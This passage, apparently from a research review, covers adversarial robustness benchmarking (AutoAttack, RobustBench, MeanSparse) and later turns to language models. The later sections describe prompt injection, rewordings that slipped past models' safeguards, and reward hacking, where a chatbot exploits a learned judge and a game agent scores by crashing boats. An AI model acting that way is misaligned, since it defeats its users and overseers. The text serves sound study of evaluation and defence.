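Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of the improved PGD, one for each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits inside the ball. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, making up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks don't need tuning for each model, which is useful because designers have little reason to tune an attack well against their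 own defence.

They tried AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, leaving aside defences that use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. (The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had restarted PGD 180 times.)

One of these defences, from September 2019, had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. No model on the leaderboard actually reached 68.7% until 2023, so anyone who trusted the published figures would have thought the field was about four years further ahead than it was.

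### Which models could enter

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and the organisers run it themselves. A standard test has to work on every submitted model, so Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of classifier: those whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These correspond closely to the three sources of useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. Such defences need attacks written specially for them, and most had made attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

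The rules also kept out some good ideas, such as randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness but is random by design. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that their restrictions might bias the leaderboard, but they thought reliable results mattered more than admitting every kind of defence. They said they would relax the rules if better standard tests appeared.

Researchers had made the norm ball standard by restricting attackers to changes they could measure. They made a similar choice when they restricted defenders to models they could attack automatically. The restriction on defenders seems easier to justify, since a leaderboard full of false records would have been useless, but both restrictions led people to work on what was easy to evaluate.

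AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies the rules. A 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient doesn't show an attack how to change the image. The defence's designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it further to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for this defence, which reduced the robust accuracy of a different network that used it to 0.16%.

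The case led Croce and colleagues to add an automatic warning. If Square Attack lowers the measured accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, and the leaderboard marks the result as potentially unreliable. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so outsiders can correct a score. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which makes this column as important as AutoAttack.

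### The record on CIFAR-10

The l-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255, has the most entries. The table gives the successive records that matter most, using the lowest accuracy found for each model:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
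| October 2020 | Larger network, extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Better use of altered training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Improved network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The RobustBench leaderboard recorded real progress. In 2017 an attacker could make the best network fail on 56% of test images, and by 2024 that had fallen to 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, although many defences had lowered it. The organisers ran the tests themselves, using attacks that had exposed dozens of inflated claims.

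Progress was also slow and took a lot of resources. Robust accuracy rose by 22.5 points between 2017 and March 2021, but by only about 7 in the next three years. The basic method was still adversarial training, and much of the later improvement came from more data. The 2024 network used 6,000 synthetic images for each of the 50,000 real training photographs in CIFAR-10.

The 2024 network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The leaderboard lists only submitted models, so a better one may exist elsewhere. Researchers may also have moved on to other problems, in which case the unchanged top score is little evidence of how hard further progress would be.

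### MeanSparse

For a time, another model appeared to hold the record. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that other researchers had already trained and added a simple operation before each activation function (the step, such as ReLU, that follows a layer's weighted sums). A layer's outputs are grouped into channels. For each channel, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training set, then replaced values near the mean with the mean itself:

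new value = μ if the old value is within ασ of μ; otherwise the old value

If μ = 2, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the correct label but that an attacker can exploit them. The method needs no further training. Computing the means on CIFAR-10 took less than two minutes for each of the two networks they timed.

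The new operation proposed by Amini and colleagues raised the 2024 record holder's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed its clean accuracy. But the operation is flat near the mean, much like rounding, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks the gradient and could explain the improvement against white-box attacks. They argued that the benefit was real because the network also did better against black-box attacks and their own adaptive attack lowered its accuracy only slightly.

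A tailored attack has since contradicted them. The leaderboard now gives the network 73.10%, the result of combining the improved PGD with BPDA. This is 0.61 points below the network they started from. The method had also appeared to improve the 71.07% network from 2023, and there the tailored attack removed even more:

| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 record holder | 73.71% | 73.71% |
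| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 2023 record holder | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust. The method raised the score by 1.57 points, apparently by making the standard attacks less effective. The results don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because every figure is an upper bound and a new attack might lower the original networks' figures too.

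The automatic warning missed both MeanSparse models, presumably because the additional drop in accuracy from Square Attack alone was too small to trigger it. A similar failure had occurred with a 2021 defence, which scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% against perturbations computed on the network it was based on.

Corrections don't always reach readers either. In July 2026, Bunzel ranked models by their AutoAttack scores and so still called the MeanSparse network the most robust, with a score of 75.28%.

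### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The 2024 record came from a study of why such a well-known problem was still unsolved. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers had simply used too little computing power. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For a network with N weights that trains on D perfectly realistic images, one of the formulas is:

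loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The loss here measures mistakes on both ordinary and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. A, B, E and the two exponents come from fitting the formula to the training runs. E is higher when the synthetic images are imperfect, so better image generators should also lower the loss.

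The formulas implied that the previous leading network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the larger network. Inefficient training therefore explained part of the slow progress.

But the remaining loss, E, corresponds to a robust accuracy of only about 90%. Even getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, enough to keep 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time busy for about 3,000 years. Their own record network needed a little over 10²¹, hundreds of millions of times fewer.

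The 10³⁰ figure is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the curve. All the networks had the same basic design, and a better training method would change the curve. It is safer to conclude that scaling up existing methods is unlikely to be enough to reach 90%.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a smaller study by Debenedetti and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that its predictions did not account for the quality of the synthetic images. Neither study suggests that computing power is useless, and the 2024 record depended on a lot of it.

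### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that have no right answer. The labelling study described earlier supports the second explanation. Of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network, 727 were judged to no longer clearly show their original subject.

The three people who took part were right about 64% of the time on those 2,629 images. If we assume that they would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set is:

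(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

Bartoldson and colleagues were struck by how closely this matches the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive but may be partly luck, because the study was small and the assumption about the other 7,371 images favours the people. The attack was also aimed at the network. One designed to fool people would presumably lower their score further, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy.

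In 39% of the 727 cases, the picture had come to look like something else, and most of the people gave it the same "wrong" label as the network. The leaderboard counts these arguably correct answers as errors, so a failure inside the lp ball doesn't always mean the classifier is flawed.

It also means a perfect score would be a bad sign. To get 100%, a network would have to call some pictures horses when people see a different animal. Researchers had already found this excessive invariance on MNIST. Nobody checked whether the record network was doing this on any of the images counted as correct.

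Leaving out the 727 images changes the scores like this:

| | All attacked images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. Bad labels may therefore put 100% out of reach, but they don't explain why networks remain so far behind people. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing such images from the benchmark. That would help, but they identified the 727 images by attacking a single network, and attacks on another network might spoil different images.

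### The cost in clean accuracy

The leaderboard lists each robust model's clean accuracy but provides little information about what an ordinary model would achieve. It includes one ordinary model for comparison, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. The 2024 record holder's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points lower, so it appears to gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

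Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's categories with much better ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy, first against the best ordinary model for each dataset and then against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design:

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Loss against the best | Loss against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
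| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

The second comparison better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since it leaves out the effect of older designs. It is only approximate, because about half of the matches use a related design when no figure exists for the exact one. The comparison with the best ordinary model is more relevant to a company that wants an accurate classifier and can choose any design.

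These averages also include many old or weak defences. On unattacked images, the ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest l-infinity scores are still 5.85 percentage points less accurate on average than the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right. The 2024 record holder misclassifies 6.32% of these images, nearly 13 times the ordinary model's 0.5%.

By Goodfellow's method, Mądry and colleagues' network was worth its price only if about 15% or more of inputs were attacks. For the 2024 record holder, compared with the leaderboard's ordinary network, the threshold is:

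1.10 / (1.10 + 73.71) ≈ 1.5%

If attacks always fool the best ordinary model, the threshold against it is 5.82 / (5.82 + 73.71), or about 7.3%. Both results apply only if attackers stay within 8/255.

### What a higher score said about other failures

RobustBench also let researchers download most of the listed models, so they could compare many robust networks at once. Croce and colleagues tested them on other versions of CIFAR-10, including one with common image corruptions and one with photographs from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on these versions. On corrupted images, they often did much better than ordinary networks, especially if they had been trained with the l2 norm.

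This is better evidence that robustness carries over than comparisons between one defended network and one undefended network, because it covers many defences of different strengths. But networks with higher robust accuracy often also had higher clean accuracy, so some of them may just have been better classifiers. The tests also didn't include an attacker who chose the damage to cause a mistake.

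Robust training against l-infinity changes generally made networks worse at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their ten classes. It also made their stated probabilities less reliable. Predictions made with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points for the robust networks and 4 for the ordinary one, mostly because the robust networks' confidence was too low. Rescaling their scores removed much of this gap, but not all of it.

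Croce and colleagues wrote that high robust accuracy on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy, because the attacks the leaderboard covers may not represent all realistic ones. They also listed other threat models they might add, such as changes to only a few pixels, several norms at once, and kinds of change the designer had not trained the model against. The four categories that Bunzel examined in 2026 still used only l-infinity and l2 limits.

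## Whether a more realistic threat model could have been measured

Blaming researchers for choosing a convenient problem would be unfair if nobody could have measured a better one. From 2018 onwards, several groups proposed replacements for the norm ball, and some produced results. When much of the field later moved to language models, it stopped using the norm ball almost entirely.

### What the critics wanted instead

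In their 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues asked for new "proxy metrics" to stand in for realistic attackers. They described a scale of changes to an image, from those nobody can see to those that leave the content barely recognisable. A good metric would place any change on that scale, so that designers could say how far along it their defence should work.

They admitted that this idea was partly circular. Some of the best measures of whether two images show similar things came from deep neural networks, the same kind of model researchers wanted to test. An attacker who can fool the classifier may be able to fool the measure too.

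Their more practical suggestion was to collect families of changes that preserve content, leave one or more out of training, and test on those. Kang and colleagues later did something similar with their benchmark of unforeseen attacks. Leaving some families out is important because a network can become very good at one particular distortion. For example, networks trained on the garbled text of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, learned to read it better than people do.

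If the changes in a family are random, the score is an ordinary average, and researchers don't need an attack that searches for the worst case. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points. Gilmer and colleagues preferred such averages to worst-case figures, but warned that the averages were unlikely to be enough against an intelligent attacker. Somebody also has to choose the families. Publishing them lets designers train on them, but keeping them secret prevents other laboratories from repeating the test.

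### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months after the critique, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm ball. Goodfellow co-authored both papers. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the whole model, including its weights, and could send it any picture they liked.

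Human judges would replace the norm. An attack would succeed only if the model called a picture a bicycle when every judge agreed it was obviously a bird, or the reverse. The organisers chose this task because people can label almost any picture reliably and because ordinary models can already reach perfect accuracy on a normal test set, so an attacker would gain little from sending ordinary photographs until one failed.

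Models could abstain on any adversarial picture, which is fairly realistic, since a social network could send doubtful pictures to a human moderator. But a model that always abstains would never make a mistake, so each model had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly.

Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The organisers left the amount open. Each team could submit up to ten pictures a day, and the organisers would publish all submissions every week. New defences had to withstand every earlier attack, so the test would get harder over time.

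The judging would not have taken much work. Attackers could search on their own computers for as long as they liked and submit only finished pictures, so a team would need at most 900 judgements per judge over 90 days. The larger drawback is that the contest gives little information for comparing defences, because a single mistake breaks a model, whether the model fails on half of all possible pictures or on one in a billion.

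Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. The contest's code repository, GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the scores:

| Model | Date | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
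| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are accuracies at 80% coverage, which normally means the model answers on 80% of the pictures and abstains on the rest. Two of the three attacks were norm-ball attacks, so the only part of the project that produced numbers mostly measured norm-ball robustness again. Brown and colleagues had also predicted that many warm-up entries would do well against these attacks and fail against others.

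By April 2020, the organisers were checking the December entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, according to a copy of the project's notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms. They apparently never launched it. In December 2025, the page *unrestricted adversarial examples* on another index, Good First Issue, listed September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code.

We therefore can't learn from the contest how well models would have done against unrestricted attackers. But researchers wrote precise rules for such a test within months of the critique, and none of them looks impossible to carry out.

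### A distance computed by a neural network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi kept the ball but changed the distance measure. Their threat model in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by running both through a trained image classifier and comparing the internal activations.

At each layer, the network produces a list of numbers for every position in a grid laid over the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the grid, and joins the results from all layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance is:

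d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

This is still an l2 norm, but it measures changes in the network's responses instead of in pixels. For example, in a network with one layer and a grid of four positions, the two images might produce identical lists at three positions and perpendicular lists at the fourth. The squared distance is then 2/4, so the distance is about 0.71.

A computer can still check whether an image is inside the limit, but it has no simple formula for the nearest permitted image. One of the paper's two attacks, a version of PGD, therefore approximates both the step and the projection. The other, called LPA, avoids projection by subtracting a penalty when the image goes too far. It looks for the image x′ that maximises

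attack loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

and adjusts λ until the result stays within the limit. The attack loss is high when the network prefers a wrong label.

The researchers asked people online how noticeable seven kinds of adversarial change were at several strengths, and LPIPS agreed well with their answers. They then trained a network on a faster version of LPA and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against an attacker who could choose among five attacks: l2, l-infinity, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG frequencies. The network had not trained on any of these attacks, but its accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on l2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on l-infinity attacks.

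This is good evidence that a better threat model than the pixel norm ball was available by 2020, at least for attackers who want to keep an image looking the same. Other researchers could use it too, and *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark covering many kinds of attack, includes LPIPS attacks alongside the usual norm-based ones. But two thirds of the images were still misclassified under at least one of the five attacks, and LPA cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

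Gilmer and colleagues were right to worry about circularity. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) attacked the LPIPS measure itself. They changed each colour value by at most 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps, and looked for the change that moved φ(x) furthest. The changes were almost invisible, but for nearly every image they tried, the LPIPS distance rose above 0.5, a level that earlier work had treated as visible to people. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also reports that imperceptible changes often change which of two images such measures score as more similar to a third.

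This error makes the threat model too narrow, because it excludes some changes that people would hardly notice. The opposite error would be worse, because the ball would then contain images that no longer show the same thing.

Ghazanfari and colleagues made LPIPS more stable by training it on adversarial changes inside an l-infinity ball. Their method therefore still relied on a norm ball, which the measure was meant to replace. On one type of distortion, an l-infinity attack lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people's choices from 83.5% to 68.4%, while the retrained version's agreement fell only from 83.0% to 74.8%.

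They then used the new measure to attack two CIFAR-10 networks trained with LPIPS. The better of the two had 9.8% accuracy under the original LPA and 0.2% under an attack limited by the new measure. The drop is hard to interpret because both attacks had a limit of 0.5, and the new measure usually gives smaller distances for the same pair of images, so the same limit allows larger changes. The researchers say that the changes were invisible, but they showed example pictures and did not ask a panel of viewers.

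### Programs that still have to run

Malware avoids the question of human vision, because the altered program only has to keep working and get past the detector.

A detector usually represents a program as a list of features, such as which permissions it requests. Security researchers call the set of all such lists the feature space, and the set of actual programs the problem space. An attack that changes only the list may be useless, because there may be no working program with the resulting features.

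Suppose a detector adds up weights for the features it finds and flags any program that scores above 0. A malicious phone app scores 3, with the permission to send text messages adding 4 points to its total. In the feature space, the attacker can remove that feature and get a score of −1. But the app makes its money by sending expensive text messages, so it would stop working. The attacker could instead copy in a harmless component from another app. This might add features worth −2.2 along with unwanted ones worth 0.4, for a net change of −1.8. Two such components would lower the score to −0.6.

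A realistic threat model for malware would list the permitted edits to the program. Some edits, such as adding code that never runs, preserve the program's behaviour by design. For others, a computer can run the altered program in isolation and check that it still does the damage. This makes part of realism easier to test for malware than for photographs, since nobody has to look at the result.

Measuring this threat model still takes more work than subtracting two images. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, and a test run shows only how a program behaves during that run. An attacker also can't follow the gradient directly, because a small step in the feature space may not correspond to any edit to the program. The result also depends on which edits are allowed, so two laboratories can compare figures only if they allow the same ones.

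### Language models without a norm ball

Work on language models is a rough natural experiment in what happens when researchers drop the norm-ball constraint. Attackers are usually allowed to send any text, and researchers test whether an attack can make the model produce something its developers have prohibited.

This difference is justified because attacks on image classifiers must be limited in some way so that the correct label stays the same. A dangerous answer is unacceptable whatever the question was, so the attacker's input doesn't have to stay close to any original input.

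Rando, Zhang and colleagues find the results so far discouraging in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They argue that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress. Their co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences described earlier.

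"Harmful" has no formal definition, so even people can disagree about whether an attack worked. It is also unclear which inputs count as attacks. A model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has arguably revealed no new weakness. Unlearning, which means removing information from a trained model, shows how definitions have become vaguer. The goal was once to make the model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular piece of data, which is an exact standard. Researchers now often want to remove a whole subject while keeping closely related knowledge, and nobody has an equally exact test for that.

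The problems are harder to solve because text is discrete. An attacker can't change a word by 8/255 the way they can a pixel, so gradients are much less useful. In early 2025, people often found the best attacks, which automated searches missed. A designer who can't run a strong attack automatically can't easily train a model to resist one or tell whether a defence works.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that some judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and that an attack may fool the judge along with the model. In the extreme case, a defence that used the same judge to block harmful answers would get a perfect score even if the judge missed half of them. This is the same circularity as with LPIPS, but worse, because here the judge decides whether an attack succeeded.

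Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat.

Of these difficulties, the unlimited set of inputs comes from dropping the norm ball, but vague definitions of harm, unreliable judges and secret updates would remain even if attackers could change only three words of a fixed question. This weakens the comparison as evidence for the norm ball. Image research was measurable partly because inputs had a precise limit, but also because researchers had a correct label for every picture and full access to the models.

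Prompt injection is a realistic problem in which success can still be measured clearly. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. If the goal is to send an email without permission, a computer can check whether the email was sent. Rando and colleagues mention test environments that measure this precisely, though these are simulations and adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work. But the attacker's options are unlimited, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack.

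### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. Some researchers think the field is struggling to make progress because it has finally started on the real problem. It could have invented toy versions of the problem for language models, such as attacks that may only add a short text of fixed length, but mostly chose not to.

Others think language models pose an easier problem than images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every situation, while an image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat. Critics reply that people can express dangerous knowledge in many ways and split a request into innocent-looking parts, so it is hard to define the forbidden answers or check that a chatbot never gives them.

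A more practical view is that companies can make failures rare by adding enough filters and monitoring. This protects users, as the paper accepts, but it makes the system harder for outsiders to study. Some researchers also note that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that robustness may have improved in the average case but only a little in the worst case.

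The practical view seems stronger than they allow. Facebook's spam defences use several layers so that no single one has to be perfect. Whether rare failures are acceptable depends on how much damage one can do, and spam is much less dangerous than help with a serious weapon.

They advise researchers to decide what a paper is for. Work on real security can study vague problems if the potential harm is clear, but work meant to improve scientific understanding should use smaller, precisely defined problems, as image research did with the norm ball. They add that if researchers can't make progress on precise problems, they have "little hope" of solving the vaguer ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a realistic attacker may have fewer options than one in a toy problem, as with the printed ballots.

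### Simpler goals for language models

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They suggest, more specifically, that some researchers study narrow behaviours that a computer can easily recognise. For example, a program can detect a slur in a model's output much more reliably than it can judge whether a long answer is harmful.

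They also suggest testing attacks on a goal that researchers know is achievable. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden input. An attack succeeds if it gets the key, so no judge is needed. Since at least one successful input exists, a failed attack shows that the search was too weak.

This would restore a useful check from image research. With no limit on the change, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If it fails, the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often failed even with no limit on the text, so researchers couldn't tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

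Schwinn and colleagues take the objections seriously. Attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, and a simplified test may miss weaknesses that appear only there. Automatic attacks had missed simple rewordings, found by hand, that got past the safeguards of most leading models. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a small problem may soon be out of date. The group promised to revisit its arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part.

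A secret key is a good target for measuring how well an attack searches, but a poor measure of whether a model is safe, because a model could reliably keep the key secret and still give dangerous advice. The proposal therefore gives up realism for tractability, as the norm ball did, but its supporters acknowledge this and present it as an addition to realistic tests.

### What realism would have cost

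Researchers could have measured several aspects of realism in image classification. Testing on random changes from held-out families required little more than a list of changes. LPIPS matches human perception more closely than lp norms do, but it makes attacks slower and attackers can fool it. Kamal and colleagues needed only six experts to set the limits for their ballot study.

Human judgement also takes little time if people only check finished attacks. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures, and three people spend ten seconds each on every picture to decide whether it still shows the same thing. That takes about eight hours in total, which is little compared with the computing that went into the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

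The norm ball was much harder to replace in training than in testing. Mądry and colleagues' method takes seven steps for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If the same three people had to approve every step, a single pass through the data would take about 2,900 hours, and training needs many passes. But researchers could still have trained inside the ball and had people judge attacks outside it, so the criticism that they chose convenience over realism applies mainly to how they tested their defences.

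Results under a more realistic threat model would have been somewhat harder to compare. People can confirm that an attack is valid but not that it is the best one available, and with no limit on the attacker, a model's score depends heavily on who is attacking it. Having the same group of attackers spend equal time on each model would reduce this problem.

Running the bird-or-bicycle contest would be the most direct way to find out whether unrestricted robustness can be measured in practice. If the organisers recorded how much work it took to break each defence, they could also rank the defences instead of only declaring them broken. For language models, researchers could test the same defences twice, once with a hidden key and once with skilled human attackers who try to get harmful answers. If both tests ranked the defences similarly, the simpler one would be a reasonable substitute for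 most purposes.

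## What the episode suggests about measurable proxies for safety

AI safety researchers often can't measure what they care about, such as whether a system will behave well in situations nobody has tried, so they measure a proxy and hope it correlates with safety. The norm ball is one of the longest-running examples, and people who know its history have drawn different lessons from it.

### What safety researchers made of it

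Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept adversarial robustness on their list of twelve problems worth working on, because companies may use neural networks to detect intruders and malware, and a detector that attackers can fool gives little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems drive progress, but warned against "focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". Malware doesn't have to resemble any harmless program, and someone trying to get past a copyright filter can compute a small change and then rotate the picture as well, so neither attacker is limited to the small changes that the lp-norm model allows.

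They also rated how neglected each of the twelve problems was. Adversarial robustness was the only one they placed among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, yet they called robustness to unforeseen attackers "fairly neglected".

Allowing more kinds of attack can only make the defender's task harder, but Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested more realistic assumptions that would make it easier. The attacker might only be able to send queries, a car might compare views from several cameras, and a defence might adapt while in use. The usual tests included none of these assumptions, so making the tests more realistic would sometimes have helped the defender.

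Carlini, who co-wrote that paper, was gloomier three years later. In July 2024 he gave a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). He presented his own field as a cautionary tale, because researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

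Carlini showed a recording in which he broke a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on the images tested. An attack that helps the classifier is probably going in the wrong direction, so he reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

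Carlini's figures describe the field in 2024. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, his public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. By September 2026, Waseda had added 2,806 more that a classifier selected. The list covers adversarial examples of every kind, so it doesn't show how many papers used a norm ball. Carlini also said that progress on CIFAR-10 had reached a plateau. The leaderboard record rose by about eight points between October 2020 and 2024, so progress had slowed a lot but not stopped.

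Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first. This is good advice if they have the choice, but the history doesn't show that every harder-sounding problem is hopeless. He conceded that his field may have picked too hard a problem, because the attacker knows the whole model and can alter any pixel. A safety problem with a weaker attacker might be easier. He also agreed with a questioner that text might be easier to defend than images, since it offers far fewer possible inputs. His bigger worry was that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He could check an image defence in two days, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

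### A judge under attack from its own student

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, focuses on a different concern, which doesn't involve a criminal or any other outsider.

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a second network. People rate some answers, the second network learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot then trains to get high scores from this learned judge. Write r(y) for the judge's score for an answer y, and π for the chatbot's behaviour, meaning how likely it is to give each possible answer. Training tries to

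maximise over π: the average of r(y)

Training a chatbot against a judge searches for the answers that score highest, much as an attack on an image classifier searches for the change that raises the loss most. If the judge gives some bad answers a high score, the search may find them. The chatbot doesn't need to intend this, because the training procedure does the searching. No norm ball limits the search, since the chatbot can write any text.

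FAR.AI reports that learned judges do give high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

maximise over π: the average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the chatbot before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the trained chatbot often gives answers that the original would rarely have given. Like a norm ball, the penalty limits how far something can move from a starting point, but it discourages large departures rather than forbidding them. The developer also controls the training that the penalty restricts, whereas a spammer can ignore any limit that researchers write down.

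A simpler method shows how much such a limit can help. The developer takes N answers from the original chatbot and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If each answer has probability q of fooling the judge, the probability that at least one of the N does so is at most N × q. With q at one in a million and N at 100, the developer keeps such an answer at most one time in 10,000, even if the judge always scores it highest. With N at a million, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The developer can limit the damage from a faulty judge by sampling fewer answers, but will find fewer improvements.

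FAR.AI's best evidence that capable systems can be fooled without small perturbations comes from the board game Go. Its researchers and their collaborators trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent made only legal moves and won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The result shows only that high skill doesn't guarantee robustness, because KataGo is a game player and not a learned judge.

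The group thought adversarial robustness was already a crowded topic. It was more excited about designs that stay safe when one part fails, for example by keeping some checks out of training so the main system never learns to pass them.

In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues blamed the lack of progress largely on a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and so wanted simpler, more measurable problems. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted broader problems, but both can be right because they address different failures.

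### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. More recently, an AI system playing a boat-racing game got a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

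To apply the law to the norm ball, we need to separate three quantities. The score is the accuracy that a paper reports under its chosen attack. The property is true robust accuracy, which covers every change in the ball. The goal is accuracy against the attackers whom the system will really face. The score can overstate success at either step:

score − goal = (score − property) + (property − goal)

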